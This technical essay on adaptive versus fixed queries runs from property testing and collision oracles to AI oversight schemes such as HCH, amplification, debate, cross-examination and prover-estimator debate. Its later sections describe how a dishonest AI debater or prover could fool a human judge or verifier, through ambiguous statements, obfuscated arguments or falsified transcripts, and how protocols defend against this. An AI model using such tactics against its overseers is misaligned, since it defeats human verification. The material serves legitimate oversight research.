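The gap for a natural problem may be smaller, and for MAX-CUT nobody knows whether there is one at all. MAX-CUT asks for the largest number of edges that can run between the groups when a graph's n vertices are divided into two groups. Songhua He's *Testing MAX-CUT in the Adjacency Matrix Model* (2026) proved that a fixed list needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ look-ups to estimate this number to within εn², and that this many are enough. An adaptive solver needs at least on the order of 1/ε³. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, a fixed list needs 100 million look-ups and an adaptive solver needs at least a million. The general theorem about squares would have allowed an adaptive solver to use only 10,000.

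With the fixed list, the solver picks about 1/ε² vertices at random, looks up every pair of them, finds the best division of this sample by exhaustive search, and scales up the result. The best earlier fixed list needed about 1/ε⁶ look-ups, or a trillion for ε = 0.01.

For the lower bounds, the solver has to distinguish two kinds of random graph. In the first, each pair of vertices has an edge with probability one half. In the second, the vertices are secretly split into two groups, and an edge is slightly more likely between the groups than inside them, say 55 per cent against 45. Any single pair still has an edge half the time, because the solver doesn't know which group each vertex is in. The solver learns something only when the queried pairs form a loop. Among three vertices, for example, the number of edges is even with probability 50.05 per cent instead of 50. A fixed list of far fewer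 than 1/ε⁴ pairs contains too few loops for the solver to tell the graphs apart from such small differences.

An adaptive solver can guess the hidden groups and then ask about the pairs where it is most confident. If it knew the groups from the start, about 1/ε² look-ups would be enough. The adaptive bound comes from limiting how fast the answers can reveal the groups. ChatGPT generated the technical proofs, which He then verified and substantially rewrote.

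### Answers that point to the next question

Much larger gaps appear when an answer names the next thing to ask about. Suppose each of 600,000 people has exactly two friends, and the solver can ask for the name of a person's first or second friend. Either everyone belongs to a separate triangle of friends, or everyone belongs to a separate ring of six. An adaptive solver can distinguish the two cases with four questions by asking for both friends of any person, then both friends of one of those friends. A non-adaptive solver that asks for both friends of 100 people learns 200 names, but these are random names in both cases unless two of the 100 people belong to the same triangle or ring. The chance of that is only about 4 per cent.

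*An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing* (2017) cites a result by Sofya Raskhodnikova and Adam Smith about graphs in which every vertex has a limited number of neighbours. Many properties of these graphs can be tested with a constant number of adaptive queries, but testing them requires at least on the order of √n queries if they are all fixed in advance, where n is the number of vertices.

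People's names are as arbitrary in the friendship rings as in a dense graph, so symmetry alone doesn't keep the gap small. In a dense graph, a yes-or-no answer never identifies a person the solver hasn't already mentioned, and one random stranger is as good as another. In the friendship rings, the answer identifies one person among 600,000, and only questions about that person's part of the network help. Gaps stay small when a short list can cover the useful follow-up questions, or when random questions can replace them. They grow large when earlier answers can point to any of a huge number of places and the solver has to look in exactly the right one.

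Yes-or-no answers can also have this effect if several of them together give a location. *Exponential quantum-classical query separations for cyclic Forrelation* (Zhang and Shao, 2026) uses tables of plus and minus signs whose positions are binary strings. Suppose the strings have 40 bits, so that each table has N = 2^40 entries. The second table is a copy of the first in which the entry at position x moves to the position we get by flipping the bits of x wherever a secret 40-bit string t has a 1. The copy may also have all its signs reversed, and the solver has to find out whether it does. A third table reveals t, one bit per look-up.

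An adaptive solver can finish in two rounds with 42 look-ups, reading 40 entries of the third table, one entry of the first, and the corresponding entry of the second. A solver with a fixed list learns nothing about the signs unless the list includes both an entry of the first table and the corresponding entry of the second, and any given pair corresponds with probability 1/2^40. With 100,000 look-ups fixed in advance, the solver is right at most 50.1 per cent of the time.

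Zhang and Shao use these tables to study *cyclic Forrelation*, a problem that a restricted kind of quantum computer can solve with very few queries. With four tables, they show that a classical solver with a fixed list needs on the order of √N look-ups. An adaptive solver can handle these tables easily, so their bound for adaptive solvers uses different ones and is only N^(1/4). For another version of Forrelation, which takes a single quantum query, *The Quantumly Fast and the Classically Forrious* (Canonne, Chen and Mestre, 2026) proves that a fixed list for functions on n bits needs close to 2^(n/2) look-ups. The best bound for adaptive solvers is about 2^(n/4). Proving a gap therefore requires both a lower bound for fixed lists and an adaptive method that beats it on every input.

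### Two probes against nearly N

The gap between adaptive and non-adaptive queries can also come close to its maximum. In *On the Advantage of Adaptivity for Sampling with Cell Probes* (Byramji, Kane and colleagues, 2026), the task is to generate random data instead of examining it. A program must produce N bits from an unlimited supply of cells, each holding a random number from 1 to N. It computes each bit separately and is measured by the largest number of cells it reads, or *probes*, for any one bit.

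The output should consist of a random string x of n bits, several copies of x, each rotated by a random amount, and the amounts themselves. For example, rotating 10110010 by three places gives 10010101. An adaptive program can produce one bit of a copy with two probes, by reading the cell that determines the rotation and then the cell that determines the corresponding bit of x. A program with fixed probes can do it with n + 1, by reading the rotation and all n cells for x.

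Byramji and colleagues proved that no other fixed arrangement is much better. With a suitable number of copies, n is only slightly smaller than N, and the program needs at least N/(log N)^c fixed probes for some constant c. With fewer probes, a statistical test can almost always distinguish the program's output from the correct one. The best earlier gap for two adaptive probes was about 2 against log N.

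Their proof concerns groups of output bits that must always agree, each made up of one bit of x and its counterparts in the copies. Suppose that no single cell influences every bit in a group. We can then replace one random setting of the cells with another in stages, each of which leaves at least one bit of the group unchanged. No stage can change the group from all 0s to all 1s, so if both outcomes are common, the bits must sometimes disagree. The program must therefore either let the bits disagree or give the group the same value almost every time, and both are wrong.

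To avoid this, the program would need a shared cell behind most of the groups. But the random rotations determine which bits belong together, and a fixed arrangement can provide such cells for only a small share of the possible rotations. Some cells may influence many outputs, but there are too few of them to make up for this. With only one copy, the argument rules out fixed arrangements of up to about √n probes. More copies make an accidental match rarer and raise the limit to nearly n.

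A gap this large requires cells that can hold many values. If each cell held one bit, flattening would replace the two adaptive probes with three fixed ones.

### A collision that selects the next function

In the examples so far, each query reads a single entry. Pavel Hubáček's 2026 result concerns an oracle that solves a whole search problem. A function from n bits to n − 1 bits has twice as many possible inputs as outputs, so at least two inputs must share an output. The *collision problem* is to find two such inputs. Cryptographers rely on its difficulty, because collisions in a secure hash function must be hard to find.

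Emil Jeřábek proved in 2016 that many parallel questions to a collision oracle are no more powerful than one. We can see why by merging three questions, each about a different function from 100 bits to 99 bits.

1. We extend each function so that it accepts 298 bits. It starts with the first 99 bits, adds the next bit, shrinks the resulting 100 bits to 99, adds another bit, and continues until it has used all 298. If two different long inputs lead to the same result, we can trace the two runs backwards until we find a step where the original function had a collision.
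2. We run all three extended functions on the same 298 bits and write their results side by side, which gives 297 bits. The combined function is one bit short of its input, so the oracle can find a collision in it. The two inputs it returns agree on all three results, and each result leads back to a collision in one of the original functions.

Merging requires the solver to know all three functions in advance. To show that this matters, Hubáček (2026), in *Black-Box PWPP Is Not Turing-Closed*, defines a problem called NESTEDCOLLISION, with two functions f and g. The function f turns n bits into n − 1. The function g takes three n-bit strings and also returns n − 1 bits. A solution consists of four strings x, y, u and v, where x differs from y, u differs from v, and

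f(x) = f(y) and g(x, y, u) = g(x, y, v).

The collision found in f selects the function in which the solver must find the second collision. Suppose f maps the numbers 0 to 7 to the numbers 0 to 3. If the oracle finds that f(2) = f(5), the solver next asks for a collision in g(2, 5, ·). If it finds f(1) = f(6) instead, the solver asks about g(1, 6, ·). Two adaptive questions are always enough, but for 100-bit strings the first answer might select any of about 2^200 functions, which is far too many to merge.

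Hubáček proved that a solver that can only look up values of f and g cannot solve the problem with a single oracle question. By Jeřábek's theorem, no fixed list of polynomially many questions is enough either. If one question were enough, the solver would have a shrinking function C, from m bits to m − 1, whose values C(w) each take at most d look-ups in f and g to compute. From any collision in C, it could find a solution with at most d more look-ups. We can assume that whenever the computation of C(w) looks up g(x, y, u), it also looks up f(x) and f(y), which at most triples the number of look-ups.

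Now suppose f and g are chosen at random. If n is 100 and each computation makes 3,000 look-ups, a given computation has less than a one in 10^23 chance of finding two inputs with the same value of f. For typical f and g, far more than half of C's inputs therefore have computations that contain no collision in f. Since C has only half as many outputs as inputs, two of these inputs must share an output, and the oracle can return them as a collision in C.

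This answer doesn't help the solver. If the two computations together contained a full solution, at least one of them would have looked up g(x, y, u) or g(x, y, v). It would also have looked up f(x) and f(y) and found a collision in f, contrary to our choice. The solver has only d look-ups left, and an adversary can answer each with a value that creates no new collision. Whatever solution the solver then proposes, the adversary can fill in the remaining values of f and g to make it wrong.

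The proof depends on the oracle being allowed to return the least useful collision. It also leaves open whether a solver could do better by studying circuits that compute f and g, and ruling that out would prove that P ≠ NP.

Hubáček worked with Bolzano, a system of language-model agents for mathematical research. Bolzano proposed NESTEDCOLLISION, but its first proof of the lower bound was wrong. Hubáček then supplied the strategy for a new proof, which Bolzano drafted and Hubáček later reworked.

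Adaptivity doesn't always add power to an oracle for a search problem whose solutions are guaranteed to exist. In 2012 Samuel Buss and Alan Johnson showed that for several such problems, including the search for a local optimum, one question can replace an adaptive series. For the problem of finding collisions, multiple questions can be merged into one only if they are asked in parallel.

### One more round with a teacher

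In a *student–teacher game*, a student with limited computing power proposes solutions to a problem, and an all-knowing teacher refutes wrong ones with counterexamples. The student must find a correct solution within a set number of rounds. Logicians use these games to study what weak theories of arithmetic can prove. In *Parallelism and Adaptivity in Student-Teacher Witnessing* (2026), Ježil and Tsintsilidas compared the value of extra rounds with that of extra proposals in each round.

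Suppose the student receives ten formulas and must give a satisfying assignment for each satisfiable one. With 11 rounds and one proposal per round, the student always succeeds. In each round, it submits the assignments it knows and fills the other places with zeros. If the proposal is wrong, the teacher must reveal an assignment for a formula the student hasn't solved. After at most ten such replies, the student knows all the assignments it needs and can submit them in the next round.

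If the student has one round fewer but can make thousands of proposals in each of the others, the teacher can refute all the proposals in a round with the same counterexample, an assignment for the first satisfiable formula that none of them solves. If the proposals together include a correct assignment for every satisfiable formula, the student can combine them and win. Otherwise it learns only one new assignment that round, however many proposals it made. Before the tenth round it has received only nine, so if all ten formulas are satisfiable, it must find the remaining assignment by itself.

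A student that could always do this would give us a surprisingly small circuit for SAT. By counting, we can find nine satisfiable formulas that let the student solve about a tenth of the other satisfiable formulas of the same length. We store these nine with their assignments, set aside the formulas they help to solve, and repeat with the rest. For formulas of 100 bits, about 660 such sets leave at most ten or so formulas, which we store individually. To test a new formula, the circuit groups it with each stored set and runs the student, using the stored assignments as the teacher's replies. If the formula is satisfiable, it is already stored or one of these runs finds an assignment.

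The general theorem therefore assumes that NP lacks polynomial-size circuits. This means that no family of circuits, one for each input length and growing only polynomially, can solve SAT. The assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, but Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if it were false. The theorem applies to any number of rounds r that grows without limit but more slowly than the input length. Under the assumption, a student can solve some problems in r + 1 rounds with one proposal per round, but not in r rounds, even with polynomially many proposals per round. By contrast, a constant number of rounds of parallel SAT queries can be reduced to one for yes-or-no problems. A SAT oracle must answer every query in a round, whereas the teacher can reject a whole batch of proposals with one counterexample.

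Extra proposals do help when each one needs its own counterexample. Suppose the student receives 12 formulas and must either name an unsatisfiable one or give satisfying assignments for all 12. The student can propose that a particular formula is unsatisfiable, and the teacher can refute this only with a satisfying assignment for that formula. The student can make all 12 such proposals in one round, or four in each of three rounds. If all 12 are wrong, the teacher's refutations provide the 12 assignments, which the student submits in a final round.

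In this game, the student can trade rounds for parallel proposals because success depends on the total number of counterexamples it can collect before the last round. Ježil and Tsintsilidas used this to prove, under the same assumption, that even one extra proposal per round adds power in a two-round game when the number of proposals grows with the input.

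## 2016–2026: oversight schemes described as oracle machines

In January 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher, described an oracle machine in which the solver and the oracle are the same person. Someone called Hugh answers a question with the help of a machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he could consult it too, so Hugh is in effect consulting copies of himself, who consult further copies. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and proposed it as a precise definition of a person's considered judgement. Hugh picks the sub-questions and can wait for one answer before writing the next question.

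Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* treats HCH as the limit of a tree of workers with no cap on its size. In practice, waiting for answers would use up a worker's 15 minutes. Ought considered stopping the clock during the wait, but that would give the worker extra time to think. The alternatives were to hand the notes to a new worker whenever an answer arrives, or to have the worker write a simple program that combines the answers. A worker who writes a program never sees the answers, so this option is much like a truth-table reduction. Ought preferred handing the notes to a new worker, which keeps the questions adaptive. Ought's *Factored Cognition* allows each worker up to 100 assistants, who answer immediately.

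### Amplification

A full HCH tree is far too large to run. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes training a model to imitate it one level at a time. A person takes a question, asks the current model a sub-question, reads the answer, and continues for a fixed number of sub-questions before giving a final answer. The model then learns to produce that final answer directly, which gives the person a better assistant for the next round. After training, the model no longer needs the tree and may answer questions in a completely different way.

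Here too, the person can use earlier answers to pick later sub-questions. Christiano and colleagues say the copies have an advantage over human teams because they can work one after another, and many tasks are hard to do in parallel.

They tried the method on five small computing tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. One task asks for the sum of a function over all six-bit strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, where a star can be either digit. The program asks for the sum with the first star set to 0 and the sum with it set to 1, then adds them. This decomposition is static, because both questions can be fixed in advance. Another task gives a rule that moves each of 64 objects to a new place, and asks where an object ends up after 32 moves. The program asks where it is after 16 moves, then where an object starting from that place would be after 16 more. To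 fix the second question in advance, the program would have to ask it for all 64 starting places.

### Hubinger's classification

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares oversight schemes by the problems they can solve when the AI systems have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm replaces the human. In the scheme the paper proposes, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Under these assumptions, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE.

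Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, extended the comparison to other schemes. A scheme *accesses* a class if, for every problem in the class, the person has a polynomial-time strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly. A follow-up, Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, raised several of the results:

| Class | Scheme | Who picks the sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
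| P | Imitating a person | Nobody |
| PSPACE | Debate | The debaters |
| EXP | Amplification with weak HCH, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling | The person |
| EXP | Market making | The model that argues |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination | The debaters |
| R | Amplification with strong HCH | The person |
| R | Market making with pointers | The model that argues |

NEXP contains the problems whose yes answers have exponentially long checkable proofs, and R contains every problem a computer can decide, however long it takes. In weak HCH, people exchange ordinary text, while in strong HCH their messages can also contain pointers to texts of any length. Approval-based amplification trains a model on a person's ratings of its answers, while recursive reward modelling first trains a second model to predict the ratings. In market making, one model predicts what the person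 will conclude, and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction.

The classes are lower bounds, so a scheme may be more powerful than the table shows. The person may be unable to check the answers, and trusts them only because the model is assumed to be optimal. One commenter objected that nobody can build an optimal model if physical machines cannot solve problems outside P efficiently, so these results don't show that real models would be safe. Another replied that knowing what happens at the optimum is still useful, but that polynomial time poorly describes what people can do, since a person can solve a SAT problem with fewer than ten clauses but cannot multiply a trillion numbers.

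### A tree fixed by its top question

In HCH and amplification, people can adapt their questions to the answers. The following argument is about what they would lose if each person had to write all their sub-questions before seeing any answers. It is an inference from the definitions, not a published result.

Under this static rule, each question determines its own sub-questions, so the top question fixes the whole tree before anyone has answered anything.

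Suppose the top question is whether there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z that makes this formula true:

(x or y) and (y differs from z).

Each variable is 0 or 1, with 1 meaning true. The first person asks what happens if x is 0 and if x is 1. The people who receive these questions do the same for y, and the next four people do the same for z. The last eight people each check the formula for one combination of values:

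| Values of x and y | True if z = 0? | True if z = 1? | Does some z work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, y = 0 | no | no | no |
| x = 0, y = 1 | yes | no | yes |
| x = 1, y = 0 | no | yes | yes |
| x = 1, y = 1 | yes | no | yes |

If x is 0, the formula fails for y = 0. If x is 1, some z works for each value of y, so the answer to the top question is yes. The static tree uses 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 people. An adaptive tree that always tries 1 first needs only seven, because it can skip x = 0 and one of the checks. With less convenient formulas, it may also have to check all eight combinations.

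A quantified Boolean formula with n variables gives a tree with n levels of sub-questions, where each question leads to at most two others. Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete, so static trees can solve every problem in PSPACE.

Adaptive questions can be replaced in the same way for other tasks. Suppose a person would ask a series of yes-or-no questions. We replace this person with people who each receive the main question and a list of supposed answers so far. Each of them asks three things at once:

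- the next sub-question that the adaptive person would ask after those answers;
- the main question again, with "yes" added to the list;
- the main question again, with "no" added to the list.

When the replies arrive, the answer to the sub-question shows which of the other two replies to return. Longer answers can be requested one bit at a time. The method works as long as every question eventually gets a reply, including questions that follow from wrong answers.

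A tree with up to 2^k − 1 different sub-questions replaces a person who would have asked k adaptive questions, as in flattening. But in a truth-table reduction, one polynomial-time solver has to write the whole list, whereas here nobody writes more than three questions. The static rule therefore doesn't reduce what the tree can solve if the tree can be as large as necessary.

Hubinger's proof for EXP needs an even smaller change. People in the tree reconstruct a computation of exponential length by asking about the machine's state after a given step and the symbols on its tape. The proof uses adaptivity only when a person needs to find a symbol some distance from the machine's reading head. The person first asks about the previous step, works out which way the head moved, and then asks about the right place on the tape. Since the head can only move left, move right or stay put, a person whose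 questions are fixed in advance can ask about the previous step and all three possible places, using four questions instead of two.

### When the tree has a budget

The static rule matters again when the number of people or levels is limited. In the path-following problem with a binary tree of depth 20, an adaptive worker can ask for the 21 bits on the path one at a time, which is within Ought's limit of 100 questions. Static workers must together ask for all 2,097,151 bits in the tree. If each worker can ask 100 questions, three levels allow at most 100 + 100² + 100³ = 1,010,100 questions, which is too few.

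Four levels of workers are enough. The top worker asks for the 31 bits in the first five layers and assigns each of the 32 subtrees below them to another worker. Workers at the second and third levels do the same with their own subtrees, and each worker at the fourth level asks for the 63 bits in its remaining six-layer subtree.

If only the top worker may ask questions, the comparison is exactly that between Turing and truth-table reductions.

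Adaptivity can also help a worker allocate the budget. In Ought's design, a worker assigns part of the budget to each sub-question and gets back whatever is unused. An adaptive worker can put the unused part toward later questions, while a static worker has to divide the budget before knowing which questions will matter.

### Debate as one path through the tree

A debate about the same formula needs only three moves. Alice claims the answer to the top question is yes, and Bob denies it. Alice picks x = 1, Bob picks a value for y, and Alice picks the opposite value for z. The judge checks the formula for these three values, and Alice wins whichever value Bob picked. If her claim had been false, Bob could have won by choosing y well.

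The debaters choose the path, and their choices depend on each other. If Alice had to name z before hearing y, Bob could set y equal to z and win, even though her claim is true. If Alice had to write all her moves before Bob wrote any of his, debate could solve only problems in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Irving and colleagues showed that debate with n alternating moves can solve problems in level n, and that it can solve all problems in PSPACE if the number of moves can grow polynomially.

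They also describe a debate about the number of primes in a range. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose Alice claims there are 173. She must also say how many of them are below 512 and how many are not, and at least one of these counts must be wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to divide that half again. After ten divisions, she is making a false claim about a single number, which the judge can check. Apart from that check, the judge only has to add and subtract.

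A debate can be much shallower than a tree of sub-questions. Suppose a person can compare any two holiday destinations and wants the best of 1,024. In amplification, the person asks for the best destination in each half of the list and compares the two, and the assistants do the same with their halves. This static tree has ten levels and 1,023 comparisons. In a debate, Alice names a destination, Bob names a better one if he can, and the judge makes one comparison. Irving and colleagues note that amplification could match this if an adversarially trained model, instead of a person, chose the sub-questions.

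### Cross-examination

Debates between people exposed a problem with letting answers depend on the line of questioning. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues found that dishonest debaters could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it meant. For example, Alice might say that a suspicious transfer "was authorised". If Bob asks for the board's minutes, she says the finance director authorised it. If he asks about the finance director, she says the board did.

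*Cross-examination* lets Bob question a copy of Alice as she was immediately after making a statement. The copy doesn't know which part of her argument the debate will examine next, and separate copies cannot communicate. If Bob asks who authorised a transfer, for example, the copy has to answer without knowing which answer would help Alice later. Alice must therefore settle the details in advance or risk contradicting herself.

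Under cross-examination, Bob's questions are still adaptive, but Alice's answers can no longer depend on where the debate went. It is as if a prover had to write down all its answers in advance instead of replying in conversation. Together, the copies of Alice can act as an exponentially long written proof, of which the judge sees only a few parts. This is why cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP.

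### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob's choices help only if he knows where Alice's argument goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this in *Debate update* with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A fast test can show that the number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime and splits her claim into two parts: it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above it. Bob knows that at least one part is false but may not know which. If he could reliably choose a false part at every stage, he could factor the number.

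Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*. If an argument has 1,024 steps and one flaw, a debater who knows where the flaw is can reach it by choosing the right half ten times, but one who has to guess reaches it with probability 1/1,024. The judge could do equally well by picking a step at random before the debate, so the adaptive path has no advantage.

The RSA example is easy to recognise, but Barnes and Christiano found that people could construct similar arguments about ordinary physics questions. They concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only claims that a randomised checker could verify from a written proof. A longer argument can be trusted only if many flaws would be needed to make its conclusion false, so that random checks would probably find one.

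One solution is to write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. Alice writes every step in a form that a person could judge, and Bob looks for a mistake. This removes the need to guess which large sub-claim contains the flaw. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the full argument may be too long to write even if an AI system can find the answer quickly.

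### Estimating instead of objecting

*Prover–estimator debate*, which appeared in June 2025, keeps the short path but changes who chooses it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a corrected version. Alice, the prover, writes a batch of sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true, without having to find a false one. Alice then chooses a sub-claim whose estimate she says is too high or too low. The debate continues with a new batch of sub-claims about the one she chose, until it reaches a claim that a person can judge directly.

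Alice writes all the sub-claims in a batch before she sees Bob's estimates, so they are static within that batch. Her choice of path and the next batch are both adaptive.

Suppose Alice makes ten sub-claims, all of which must be true for her conclusion to hold. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. He can also say that exactly one is false, so that his estimates are consistent with rejecting her conclusion. If Alice picks a sub-claim at random and says that Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 when the sub-claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gains nothing:

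0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

However, Bob can also cast doubt on a true argument of this kind. Even if all ten sub-claims are true, he can reject the conclusion while lowering the probability of each by only ten percentage points, which leaves Alice only a small error to point to. The protocol therefore works well for honest provers only if their arguments are *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the sub-claims cannot greatly change the probability of the conclusion.

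A conclusion that rests on a large majority is more stable. If 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, Bob has to cast doubt on at least 100 of the 400 to remove the majority. If he spreads that doubt evenly, he has to lower the probability of each favourable study by 25 percentage points, which gives Alice a larger error to expose.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover with a stable argument can expect at least a certain reward, even against a dishonest estimator. An honest estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can limit a dishonest prover's average reward, even if the argument is unstable. The protocol may therefore reject a correct argument, but it does not reward obfuscation. The estimator's work grows by a factor of 2^(3q) for a batch of q sub-claims, which is about a billion for ten sub-claims, so batches have to be small. Lijie Chen, Jiawei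 Li and Zhiyang Xun corrected the 2025 version's definition of stability and its main theorem.

### How much the judge has to read

In these protocols, the debaters do most of the adapting. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) counts the bits that a judge reads from the input and the transcript to work out how much the judge needs to adapt.

Suppose a circuit with 2^20 gates (about a million) could compute the judge's verdict from the input and the transcript. Alice writes down the output of every gate, so the judge doesn't have to run the circuit. Bob then names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, or points out that the final output supports him. The judge reads the 20 bits that identify the gate, then the gate's output and its two inputs, which makes 23 look-ups however long the debate was. The judge needs only two rounds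 of look-ups, because the 20 bits are always in the same places and the other three can be read together.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this method to prove that O(log n) look-ups are enough for every problem in PSPACE, even if the solver also gets a polynomial-length hint for each input length. They used the flattening bound to prove that O(log n) look-ups cannot solve anything more. A judge who makes a·log₂ n adaptive look-ups can reach fewer than n^a places across all possible answers. The judge's whole plan therefore fits in a polynomial-length table that shows where to look after each series of answers. The debate can also be cut to polynomial length by leaving out rounds that the judge could never look at.

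The same bound shows why the judge has to adapt. If the correct answer can depend on any bit of the input, the judge must be able to reach every bit. A judge with a fixed list must therefore read all n input bits, while an adaptive judge needs at least about log₂ n look-ups. For a million-bit input, that means a million look-ups with a fixed list and at least about 20 with an adaptive judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that about 20 are enough for any problem with an input of this size, but their general method would take 43 if the judge's circuit had a trillion gates.

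The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and know the circuit that determines the verdict, but nobody can write out a person's judgement as a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so few look-ups would still be enough if the debaters had limited computing power, or if the judge had to consult a person about values.

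## 2026: checking computations that consult human judgement

Debate needs two AI systems of similar ability, one of which argues for the truth. In 2026 cryptographers worked out how a person could check a single AI system that may be lying, and how much more work this takes when the system's questions depend on earlier answers.

The sum-check protocol also checks a single prover, but it fails when the computation consults a person, because Arthur has to evaluate a polynomial at points where the variables are neither 0 nor 1. An accountant can judge a payment that went abroad (1) or one that did not (0), but not one whose "went abroad" value is 3. Human judgement therefore has to be treated as an oracle.

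For this reason, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute holds that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it *relativises*, meaning it still holds when the prover and verifier can both query an arbitrary oracle. The team offers this as a heuristic for human verifiers, not a theorem. Debate passes the test, but sum-check does not. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) looked for single-prover proofs that also pass it.

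### One answer in a million

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) showed that no such proof can work for every computation and still save the verifier many questions. Suppose a program asks an expert about a million payments and reports whether the number of suspicious ones is even. The number is odd, but the prover claims it is even. The prover picks one payment at random and behaves exactly as an honest prover would if the expert's answer about that payment were the opposite.

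In that imagined world the claim is true, so the verifier would accept it. The verifier can notice the difference only by asking the expert about that particular payment, and with 1,000 questions the chance of doing so is at most 0.1 per cent. Further conversation with the prover doesn't help, because every reply fits the imagined world. Assuming that the prover has limited computing power doesn't help either, because telling this lie takes hardly more computation than answering honestly.

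Barbara and colleagues' theorem covers computations of any length t. If the oracle's answers are random, some t-step computations cannot be checked with a number of oracle queries that grows more slowly than t, even if the verifier can do a polynomial amount of other work. A proof system that saves queries therefore has to restrict either the computation or the oracle.

### Robust computations

Chen and colleagues mainly restrict the computation. They call it *ε-robust* if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. Suppose an expert would find 2,000 of a company's 10,000 payments suspicious, and a program reports whether more than half are. A prover would have to falsify at least 3,001 answers to change the output, so the program tolerates errors in 30 per cent of the answers for these accounts. A program that reports whether the number of suspicious payments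 is even tolerates no errors, because changing any one answer changes the output.

They justify this restriction by arguing that people make mistakes, so an output that depends on a handful of human answers would not mean much anyway.

The program in this example can write all 10,000 questions before the expert answers any. The prover runs it and keeps a transcript, a list of every question with its answer. The check then has three parts:

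1. The prover gives an interactive proof that the transcript leads to the claimed output. The verifier needs to read only a few entries, and will almost certainly reject if every transcript that leads to this output differs from the true one in more than a fraction ε of its entries.
2. The verifier puts the questions in those entries to the expert and compares the answers.
3. The prover shows that the program really would have asked those questions in those places.

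Without the third part, the prover could replace payment 17 with a more suspicious one, and the expert would confirm the recorded answer. Deriving the questions from the accounts doesn't involve the expert, so an ordinary interactive proof like sum-check is enough here. This proof establishes that the entries the verifier has read come from the true transcript. If the claim is false, robustness ensures that the true transcript is far from any transcript that would support the claim. The expert has to answer about 1/ε questions, multiplied by a factor that depends on the desired confidence, regardless of the number of payments.

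### When questions depend on earlier answers

Now suppose the program's first question about each payment is whether it was for goods or services. The second question is whether the goods are missing or, for services, whether the invoice contradicts the contract. A yes to the second question makes the payment suspicious. There are now 20,000 questions on two levels.

The third part of the check no longer works. To show that "Are the goods missing?" is the right question about payment 17, the prover has to use the expert's first answer, so the derivation contains an oracle call. Chen and colleagues therefore check the derivation the same way as the original computation. They start at the last level, and the proof for each level leaves the verifier with a few more entries to check at earlier levels. Only the first-level questions follow from the accounts alone, and an ordinary interactive proof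 is enough to check them.

This recursion has a gap. The proof for each level guarantees only that *some* transcript close to the right one would produce the questions. There may be many such transcripts, and the prover could wait to see which entries the verifier reads before choosing one.

To prevent this, the prover must first send a checksum for each level. Suppose the true answers on some level are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the checksum is the number of 1s and the sum of their positions, here 3 and 8. If the prover sends 2 and 5 instead, and its version differs from the truth in only one place, it must have changed the third answer. The real checksums use two numbers for each change they must allow for, and at most one transcript near the true one matches them. The prover can still choose a false transcript, but it cannot switch to another later.

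The definition of robustness must also account for questions that depend on earlier answers. If the prover falsely records that payment 17 was for services, the second question changes, and the expert's answer may change too. Only the first answer counts as an error, because the second is a true answer to the new question. In this example each false answer affects one payment, so a prover still has to falsify 3,001 answers, but these are now only 15 per cent of the total.

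The table compares the four protocols, leaving out constants, most logarithmic factors, the length of the questions and the factor for confidence. Here ℓ is the number of questions, d the number of levels, D the depth of the circuit that represents the program, and n the length of the input.

| Protocol | Adaptive queries? | Queries by the verifier | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
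| Interactive proof | No | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | D |
| Interactive proof | Yes | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Cryptographic | Yes | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Constant |
| Cryptographic, for polynomial oracles | Yes | 1 | n | log n |

For the interactive proofs, adaptivity multiplies every cost by about d. The rounds increase because there is one proof for each level. The queries increase because all the levels share one allowance for errors. With 20 levels, the proof about the first level may tolerate only a fraction ε/20, so the verifier has to read 20 times as many entries. The proof about the first two levels tolerates ε/10, and so on. Adding up the 20 proofs gives

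(20/ε) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) ≈ 72/ε

entries, compared with 1/ε for a single level. This protocol saves the expert work only if the levels contain, on average, well over 1/ε questions each. For a chain with one question per level, the verifier might as well ask the expert everything.

### Committing to the whole transcript

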